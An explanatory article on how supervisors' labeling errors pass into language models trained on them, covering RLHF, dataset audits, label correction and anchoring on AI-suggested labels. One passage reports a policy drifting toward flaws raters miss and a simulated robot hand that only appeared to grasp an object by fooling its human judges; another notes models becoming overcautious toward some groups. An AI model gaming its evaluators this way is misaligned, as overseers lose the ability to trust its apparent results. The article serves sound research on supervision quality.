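# How Supervisors' Mistakes Pass into the AI Models They Train

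## What does it mean for a model to absorb its supervisor's mistakes?

A large language model is a program that produces text. It gets most of its knowledge from a huge collection of writing. Its behaviour with users, such as answering a question or declining a dangerous request, comes largely from a later stage of training, in which people or other models show it good answers, mark its answers right or wrong, or choose between them. These supervisors make mistakes. People hurry, misread instructions and believe confident nonsense, and models that mark answers miss some kinds of error. The trained model may then give the same wrong answers to questions nobody marked. It may also become more accurate than its supervisors, or more accurate overall but worse on one particular kind of question.

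Here, the supervisor is the person or model whose labels, comparisons, scores, hints or critiques developers use to train another model, the student. Ground truth is the correct answer or judgement, which the supervisor may miss.

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor labels short factual claims as true or false, and developers train a student model on those labels. The supervisor and student then both judge 1,000 new claims for which the developers know the correct answers, and the supervisor gets 800 right. How the student judges the other 200 depends partly on how it acquired its abilities.

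### How a language model is trained

Training begins with pretraining. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany, then Italy, as if completing a list. Still, a base model has learned a great deal about which claims are true, which is why the student in the invented case has any chance of outperforming its supervisor.

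The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with answers. Developers usually compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on the answer alone. An answer may be a demonstration, which is a full reply that a person or a stronger model wrote, or a label, such as the claim checker's yes or no. In either case, training adjusts the parameters to make the supervisor's answer more probable, and it does so in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

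Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra component that outputs a single score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

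P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, so each comparison changes the score gap in proportion to 1 − P. A choice given a 5% probability therefore has nineteen times the effect of one given 95%. This weighting is the same whether an unlikely choice was correct or a misclick.

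In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what the annotators wanted. An annotator's mistake therefore reaches the policy indirectly, by shaping the reward model, which scores answers that no annotator reads. The datasets can be small. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, used about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

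Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier (a program or model that checks an output and returns a reward) replaces the reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this suits mathematics and code, where a program can compare the output with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers use a model that applies written scoring criteria, so training depends heavily on that model's judgement. In some 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models and then use them all as teachers for one final student, so each teacher is also a supervisor that can pass on its own mistakes.

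### Where a mistake can enter

Seven kinds of supervision appear in these recipes, and each can be wrong in its own way.

- A demonstration is a full answer for the student to imitate. An annotator writes that water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest, where it really boils at about 70 °C.
- A label is a short verdict on one item. An annotator marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as false.
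- A comparison is a choice between outputs. An annotator prefers the longer of two biographies and overlooks its wrong birth date.
- A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a model, scores an output. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. A rubric that takes the request at face value rewards vocabulary lists for beginners.
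- An answer key or a test suite tells a verifier what to accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a coding task whose hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions. Valid solutions without that function fail, which makes them false negatives: correct outputs that the verifier rejects. The opposite fault, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also documents, is a test that checks too little and lets an incomplete fix pass, a false positive.
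- A hint is information that the model sees during training and lacks in use, often under the name of privileged information. Lambert describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor had a model review their coding model's work and insert a hint wherever it spotted a common bug. A mistaken hint would flag a line that was fine.
- A critique is a written comment on a particular output. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises a draft against written principles and revises it, and developers fine-tune on the revision. A critique that takes a sober account of a massacre for an encouragement of violence would strip out the history.

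A wrong label spoils one training example, whereas a faulty test or rubric line affects every one of the many attempts the policy makes at that task during reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues note that the bad criterion in their Spanish learner example misgrades one response and then, when used as a reward, trains the model to put the surface wording of a request ahead of its context.

### Random and systematic error

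Two supervisors with the same error rate can have very different effects, because they may make different mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from survey research to describe how this happens. An annotator's label equals the true value plus an error, β + ρ + σ, where β stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ for the circumstances of the moment. The paper illustrates these terms with claims much like those in the invented case. For β, the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is ambiguous enough to mislead a careful reader. For ρ, an annotator without medical knowledge rejects, on both passes, the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. For σ, an annotator correctly places Venus nearer the Sun on one pass but gets it wrong on the next because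 of fatigue or distraction.

A mistake's effect on the student depends on whether anything in the text predicts it. A random error does not depend on any feature of the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. A systematic error follows a pattern in the question or answer, so a model can learn to predict it or, when it writes the answers itself, to trigger it. A stable trait in an annotator does not always produce systematic errors. An annotator who is careless about everything makes random errors, because the carelessness is unrelated to the content of the claims. An annotator who lacks medical knowledge makes systematic errors, because the mistakes occur on medical claims, which are easy to recognise.

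Suppose the supervisor's answers were wrong 20% of the time, purely at random. Four in five labels would still be right for every kind of claim the student learned to recognise, so a student that learned the most common answer for each kind would be more accurate than its supervisor. Now suppose the supervisor tends to accept claims that quote precise figures. Of the 1,000 test claims, 100 are false but quote an exact percentage, and the supervisor accepts 60 of them. If the training labels have the same bias, the most common answer for that kind of claim is wrong, and more labels from the same supervisor will not help.

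The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. If annotators choose the worse answer 20% of the time at random, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score gap is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points in favour of the better answer, so the reward model still ranks the better answer higher. If they choose the worse answer 60% of the time, the gap becomes ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.4, and the reward model ranks the worse answer higher.

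A satellite-mapping example with real labels shows that a model can avoid some of its supervisor's mistakes. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on 8.6 million pixels of an existing crop map, the CDL. The classifier agreed with independent human readings of the land more closely than the map did. Of the pixels the map called cultivated, 69.3% really were, compared with 86% of those the classifier called cultivated. The proposed explanation is that the classifier learned the dominant pattern in the labels, so it correctly classifies an isolated mislabeled pixel that still looks like the land it shows. According to the study, the classifier would also have learned any bias the map applied consistently to a whole type of land cover, but the data cannot show whether this happened.

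The effect of a supervisor's mistakes also depends on the student's own weaknesses. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that train on answers they generate themselves, notes that two sources with identical error rates can train a model differently. Noise that is independent of the input leaves the best solution unchanged, up to quite high rates, whereas noise concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong reinforces those failures. The second kind is a particular worry when the supervisor is a model similar to the student. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. This probably understates human bias, since people often share misconceptions, but it suggests checking AI feedback for bias first.

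### Mistakes and disagreements

A label that another annotator would dispute may not be a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes errors from legitimate variation by the reason behind the label. Labels that result from sloppiness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface are errors. Legitimate variation comes from real ambiguity in the task or differences in what people value, and better training of annotators cannot and should not remove it.

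Much of the disagreement about chatbot answers seems to be legitimate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. By their definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples they read by hand, answer length was a factor in roughly four cases out of ten, while errors were a factor in only 14% and 24%. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and it is hard to say what the ground truth would be.

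Standard training tends to erase the distinction between a mistake and a difference in taste. Developers often keep only the majority choice, which treats the person who liked the short answer as mistaken. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. A policy trained on such scores learns one group's taste as though it were correct. That may be a failing, but it differs from learning a falsehood, and correcting labels would not fix it.

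Counting votes is not enough to tell the two apart, and even a unanimous label can be wrong, since annotators can share a misconception. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, collects an explanation with every label, so researchers can inspect the reason for it. The invented case avoids these difficulties by using yes/no claims that each have one true answer, so any wrong answer is a mistake.

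### Counting what the student copied

Back, then, to the 1,000 claims. The student repeats 120 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes and adds 40 of its own.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Supervisor wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The student's accuracy is 84%, four points above the supervisor's. Inheritance is the student's repetition of the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs. Here the student repeats 120 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes, or 60%. Student–supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. Both are right on 760 inputs and both give the same wrong answer on 120, so they agree on 880 of 1,000, or 88%.

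Whether four points is a large gain depends on how much there was to gain. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels, introduced a measure for this, the performance gap recovered (PGR). They train a second copy of the student on ground truth and treat its accuracy as the ceiling. PGR is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers when it has only the supervisor's labels. With a ceiling of 95%:

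PGR = (84 − 80) / (95 − 80) ≈ 0.27

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. When a stronger student outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its data, as this one does, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

Accuracy and PGR don't measure which mistakes the student makes. Another student could correct all 200 of the supervisor's mistakes and make 160 new ones. It would have the same accuracy (84%) and PGR (0.27), but its agreement with the supervisor would be only 64%.

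A student that repeated none of the supervisor's mistakes could agree with the supervisor only on the 800 claims the supervisor got right, so agreement above 80% means the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement of 88% implies at least 80 shared mistakes. The student in fact repeated 120, but its 40 new mistakes lowered agreement. Agreement below 80% does not rule out copying. For example, a student that copied 60 mistakes and added 150 would agree on only 71% of the claims.

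Shared mistakes don't quite prove copying, because some claims may mislead anyone. A student trained on correct answers, which sets the ceiling, still gets 50 claims wrong. Even if all 50 were among the supervisor's 200 mistakes, they would account for only 50 of the 120 shared mistakes. The supervisor's labels are the likely cause of the other 70. Burns and colleagues interpreted agreement this way, and often found it noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

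Amplification means that a mistake becomes more frequent in the student's outputs than it was in the supervision. This can happen even when the student is more accurate overall, as it is here, at 84% against the supervisor's 80%. Of the 100 false claims that quote an exact percentage, the supervisor accepted 60. Suppose the student accepts those 60 and 30 more, which are most of its 40 new mistakes. Its error rate on this kind of claim is then 90%. On the other 900 claims, the supervisor made 140 mistakes and the student makes 70. Both changes can come from the student's habit of giving the most common answer for each kind of claim, which removes mistakes that the supervisor makes occasionally and increases those that it makes more than half the time.

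### When the supervisor cannot check the answer

Calculating most of these figures requires someone who knows the true answers. That is not much of a problem for a chatbot's reply about boiling points, because a second annotator with a reference book can catch the first one's mistake. Burns and colleagues consider a harder case, a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and there would be no ground-truth labels for training a ceiling model.

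Supervision starts to fail well before that point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Such mistakes are unlikely to be random. People miss the flaws that are hard to see, and a policy can drift towards those flaws during training without anything like an intention to deceive. The paper also describes an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, so it only appeared to reach the object. On one view, a more capable model might learn to predict its human rater's judgments in general, including the mistaken ones.

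Checking the result gets harder for the same reason. In the invented case, developers could still measure the 88% agreement without the correct answers, but they could not interpret it without knowing the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, 88% agreement means that the student shares some of its mistakes, but if the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the student could reach 88% agreement without copying any.

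## How often is human feedback wrong, and does correcting it change the trained model?

In the invented case, the developers know that the supervisor is right 80% of the time. Developers who pay people to compare chatbot answers rarely know how often those people are right, because nobody has recorded the correct choice for each pair. Researchers have tried to estimate the error rate by checking public datasets. Their estimates for the best-studied dataset range from about 25% to over 40%, but the researchers counted different things, and some of what they counted was not annotator error.

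That dataset is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022. It contains about 160,800 training pairs. Each pair is a conversation with two replies, one that a crowdworker chose and one that they rejected. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply.

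### What the audits counted

The highest estimate of the error rate comes from the smallest sample. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to find mathematics questions in HH-RLHF, drew 50 at random and had three annotators check the chosen answers. Over 40% were wrong. The sample is so small that the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 55%, and the rate may differ for other subjects.

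A wrong answer in a chosen reply doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator chose wrongly. When one user asked for the square root of 9, the annotator did make a mistake by preferring 3.16 to 3. But when another asked for z in 23z + 3 = 10, the chosen reply gave 0.7 and the rejected one 2.6. The answer is about 0.30, so the annotator picked the closer of two wrong replies. That label is sound as a comparison, but it does harm when developers also use the chosen replies as demonstrations, as they often do with this dataset, because fine-tuning then teaches the model that z is 0.7.

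The harmless part has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of its roughly 42,000 chosen replies. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The annotators were following their instructions, which were only to identify the more harmful reply. But a model trained on their choices may learn to treat failing to understand a question as a good response. The harmless part also mentions Muslims and Jews more often than the helpful part does. Small models that the researchers trained on the dataset became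 overcautious to different degrees about different groups.

*Elephant in the Room* (2024) presents a cleaned version of the HH-RLHF dataset that leaves out 3,604 training pairs as empty, repetitive, toxic or too vague to judge. Of the remaining 72,652 pairs, 20,938 (29%) are tagged "Opposite", meaning the preference goes against the original label. In the test data, this share ranges from 24% in one helpfulness subset to 45% in another, so a single error rate for HH-RLHF would hide large differences between its parts.

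A more recent audit looked for individual records that might be wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) show a language model one record as an example and measure how this changes the probability it gives to the responses or labels in similar records. A record that lowers this probability may be mislabelled. They applied the method to HelpSteer2, in which people grade replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and it flagged 344 of the 8,433 replies with the top grade. Some of the flagged replies closely resembled a reply graded below 2, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, examined 70 such pairs. It found the same flaw in both replies, despite their opposite grades, in 18 of these pairs, compared with 4 of 70 comparable pairs from unflagged records. The flaws included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. Neither figure is an error rate for HelpSteer2,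 since both samples contain only similar replies with opposite grades, but the gap suggests that mistakes are more common among the flagged records and that a program can find some of them.

*The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) cites a test in which well-trained workers sorted reviews into positive and negative with 95.3% accuracy. Comparing two chatbot replies is harder, and in many pairs neither reply is clearly better.

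### What agreement between annotators shows

When the right answers are unknown, researchers commonly measure how often two people agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in an early project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers and the labellers they employed agreed 77% of the time, give or take two points. Later researchers still use the comparisons from that project, known as TL;DR.

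Agreement of 77% is compatible with very different error rates. If the researchers were always right, the labellers were wrong 23% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.77

which gives e ≈ 13%. And if the two groups shared misconceptions, both could have been wrong much more often than 23%.

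Careless choices and close calls are also hard to tell apart. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary chatbot users who now and then choose between two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. In their formula, the probability that a user picks the stronger model's reply is

P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a careful judge would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for full care. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive to two nearly equal models (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or mostly careless about two very unequal ones (μ = 1, η = 0.2). The data look identical in both cases. Someone has to estimate μ separately, which Cai and Li suggest experts could do with a few dozen prompts.

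### Why a reward model's disagreement does not prove a label wrong

A reward model can check far more labels than experts can. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one on all the original labels in a dataset, then scored the same pairs with it. If the rejected reply scored higher than the chosen one, they treated the label as a mistake and flipped it. They flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

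The idea is that a reward model learns the dominant pattern and fails to fit isolated mistakes, much as the crop classifier overrode mislabelled pixels. But a correct label can also go against the pattern. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model may disagree with a label. The pair of answers may lack any strong feature to rank it by, so the score gap is near zero and its sign means little. Or the pair's features may conflict with stronger ones the model learned from other pairs. This happens when an annotator rightly prefers a two-line answer in a dataset where annotators usually prefer longer ones.

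If the annotators' error is systematic, flipping can make the labels worse. Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer reply contains a false statement, and annotators choose it anyway in 60. If a reward model learns to prefer the longer reply, its predictions match the 60 wrong labels and contradict the 40 right ones. Flipping those 40 makes all 100 labels wrong. The 25% and 20% are the shares of labels that one reward model failed to fit, so the true error rates could be higher or lower.

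### What correction did to the trained models

To test the effect of the flips, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model on each version of the labels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then compared each trained model with the same model before DPO on 4,000 test examples per dataset. The table shows how often Claude preferred the DPO-trained model.

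| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o labels with targeted corrections (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Training on the original HH-RLHF labels hardly helped, but flipping a quarter of them added 4.7 points. With 4,000 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 4.7-point gain is probably real, while the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could be chance. It is harder to tell whether the flipped labels are more correct, because the judge is a language model and may share the reward model's preferences. Flipping also makes the labels more uniform, which makes them easier to learn from whether or not they are right.

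The last row shows the method the paper is named after. GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels identifies the pairs GPT-4o probably got wrong, and human labels replace GPT-4o's on those pairs. Only 6–7% of the pairs needed a human label. The human labels came from the flipped datasets rather than from new annotators, and the same datasets served as ground truth. The reported rise in accuracy on HH-RLHF, from 74.7% to 89.6%, therefore measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already edited.

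Earlier work had shown that correcting labels helps reward models too. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), flipping suspect labels and softening them each reduced the damage. A soft label trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence in the annotator's choice instead of certainty. The methods differed mainly on ambiguous pairs and probably mislabelled ones.

In the 2026 audit, Song and colleagues found smaller gains when they retrained a model with DPO after repairing or removing the HH-RLHF records their method had flagged. The model's accuracy in ranking test pairs rose by 0.5–0.6% overall, and by 3.1–3.5% on test pairs whose labels they had reversed. Their method sends only 1–5% of records for checking, so a large effect would have been surprising.

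They also found that when bad labels stayed in the data, the model mostly did not learn them. During training, it ranked the chosen reply higher in 71% of clean pairs but in only 41% of the pairs that their checks had confirmed as contradictory. This is good evidence that a model can filter out some of its supervisors' mistakes, but the method only finds labels that contradict those of similar records. If annotators make the same mistake on every similar record, the labels agree with each other, and nothing in those records would steer the model away from the mistake.

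Selecting good examples may matter as much as correcting bad ones, although the evidence is mixed. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a third of a GPT-4-labelled dataset, selecting the examples whose competing replies were all of similarly high quality. With one training method, the win rate on a standard benchmark was 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset. With DPO, the win rate was slightly lower than for the full dataset. On a dataset with human labels, the gain was about 0.2 points with either method.

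### How much noise training tolerates

Modest gains from correction make sense if training still works with many wrong labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measures how performance falls as the share of wrong labels grows. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons, and training made it worse only when the labels were completely random. These results fit the Bradley–Terry arithmetic for random mistakes.

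Three types of noise did similar damage at the same rate. This seems to be evidence that the structure of errors doesn't matter, but an experiment on noise types tests for errors concentrated in one recognisable group only if one type reverses most of that group's labels. In the invented case, for example, the supervisor was wrong about 20% of claims overall but usually wrong about one kind.

More recent methods allow the error rate to vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a training method that estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using logistic regression on features of the example. One feature is how strongly the model being trained favours one reply over the other. This is more realistic than a single rate for the whole dataset, but it shares a weakness with label flipping, because a model that has absorbed its annotators' bias will confidently favour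 the wrong reply where they were biased.

### Where the mistakes come from

Lack of knowledge mostly causes systematic errors, as with the annotator who knew no medicine. Cai and Li point out that people now ask chatbots about so many subjects that hired annotators may not know the topic of a given question. Users know more about their own questions, but nobody pays them to be careful.

Fatigue and time pressure can cause either random or systematic error. Cai and Li assume that a careless user chooses at random, which would be random error. A tired person may instead take a shortcut, such as picking the longer or more confident reply, and that error is systematic because length and tone are visible in the text. An AI system's suggestion can act as another such cue if the annotator sees it first. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that flawed replies received top grades in HelpSteer2 because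 raters favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is made up. A habit of clicking on the first reply is less of a problem if the software shuffles the order. The error is then random, because nothing in the reply itself reveals where it appeared on the screen.

This also limits how well developers can screen out bad annotators. Cai and Li infer attentiveness from how often a user prefers the stronger model's replies. Someone who always picks the longer reply would pass as attentive if the stronger model wrote longer replies.

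When instructions are unclear, each person applies their own rule. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get varied data. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, some workers tried to provoke the model with questions about alphabet soup and others with questions about violent crimes. Each person's reading of the instructions affects their work consistently, but across many workers the differences may partly cancel, unless most of them misread the instructions in the same way.

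Some mistakes come from forcing people to choose. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a quiz of 30 simple sums, three of which had no correct option. Participants typed their answers, so they could have objected. They averaged 26.5 correct answers on the 27 normal questions, but 14 people caught none of the three faulty ones. In a preference dataset, the same compliance produces a confident-looking choice between two bad replies. Meta avoided this with Llama 3.1 by letting annotators write their own answer when neither reply was good enough.

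### Do annotators have a preference at all?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption made so far, that an annotator has a preference and sometimes reports it badly. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 report that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people have no opinion but answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from three other kinds of response: genuine preferences; constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind; and measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.

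Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 44 cases, the same annotator gave identical replies to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

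These cases show that inconsistent scoring happens, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader counts are hard to interpret. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, while an appendix gives about 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs. In about half of the 136 pairs, the two replies were not identical, so the annotator may simply have preferred one.

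PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, allows a better test of the opposing view that such inconsistency is noise and averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 71% of ratings by the same person were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the noise averaged out, with means of 48.2 and 49.3. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of annotators gave ratings that far apart, and the means were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding annotators would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers may think that one reactor prompt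 really is worse, but the two pairs show that you can't tell from individual inconsistency alone whether an average is biased.

The same distinction applies to comparisons. Annotators with no preference do little damage if they choose at random, but they can reverse the result if they all choose the same way. Suppose 60% of annotators have a real preference, and 70% of those favour a short, accurate reply over a long, vague one. If the other 40% choose at random, the short reply gets 42% + 20% = 62% of the votes and still wins. If they all pick the longer reply by default, the short reply gets only 42% and loses.

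Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the second situation is common. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The way they measured inconsistency weakens this evidence. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent. And in a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half also changed 11, so part of the effect may come from changing who is on the panel.

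If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, developers should check whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They would discard non-attitudes, reword questions that produce constructed preferences, repair confusing interfaces, and keep genuine disagreements as information about what different people value. The simplest check is to show annotators 5–8% of their items twice, which in one worked example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items are good at catching annotators who answer at random, but those errors would largely average out. They don't catch an annotator who picks the longer reply every time, or one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Rewording prompts can expose some of the remaining bias, at greater cost. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a reward model trained on data filtered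 this way performs better.

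## Do annotators with AI assistance make fewer mistakes or take over the AI's?

One way to reduce annotators' mistakes is to have a model suggest labels or point out flaws, and have a person accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Developers use the resulting labels to train the next model or measure the current one's accuracy. Annotators who check the suggestions carefully can produce a dataset with fewer mistakes than they or the model would have made alone. Otherwise, the model's mistakes enter the training or test data as human-approved labels.

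People's judgements tend to move towards a suggestion they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This does no harm when the suggestion is right, so the effect on the dataset depends on what annotators do with right and wrong suggestions. Suppose a share e of the suggested yes/no labels is wrong, and annotators let a fraction u of the wrong ones stand and overturn a fraction o of the right ones. The share of wrong labels in the final dataset is

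e × u + (1 − e) × o

An annotator who accepts every suggestion has the same error rate as the model. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, and an annotator catches half of them but also overturns 6% of the 90% that are right, then 5% + 5.4% = 10.4% of the labels end up wrong. That is slightly worse than not checking.

### How far annotators follow suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, the excerpts came from New Yorkers discussing vaccines and COVID-19, and the labels were themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 gave. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, agreement rose to between 81% and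 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the community. By majority vote, unassisted annotators found only 4 excerpts out of 200 in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators given suggestions found 19. Those given suggestions also felt more confident and said they understood the community better. They did not work faster, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

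Experts follow suggestions too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy specialists to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already on the page. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for agreement at chance level and 100% for complete agreement. Average agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The rise ranged from about 3 points for one specialist to 55 for another, so the average from four people is not a precise estimate. The specialists also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96.

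In an earlier stage of the same study, two specialists who drew up a list of topics after seeing GPT-4's list settled on 12, most of them GPT-4's, while two who worked without it found 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these topics, including policing and surveillance, were missing from GPT-4's list altogether. The five were rare in the interviews, but the specialists insisted on keeping policing and surveillance.

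Both experiments show that many of the final labels would have been different if a different model had made the suggestions. Neither shows that the labels got worse. Deciding whether an excerpt expresses mistrust is partly interpretation, and a suggestion may help a tired reader notice a theme they would have missed.

### Why a model scores well on labels it suggested

When annotators adopt a model's suggestions, the model's measured accuracy rises even though the model has not changed. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that annotators also gave with the share of the annotators' labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For one theme,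 health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

In the invented case, this can happen even when assistance improves the labels. The student judged 840 of the 1,000 claims correctly, and the supervisor shares 120 of its 160 mistakes. Suppose the student now suggests the labels and the supervisor reviews them. The supervisor accepts all 840 right answers, leaves the 120 shared mistakes because they look right, and corrects half of the other 40. The reviewed labels contain 140 mistakes, which is fewer than the supervisor's 200 or the student's 160. But the student disagrees with these labels on only 20 claims, so it appears 98% accurate when it is 84% accurate.

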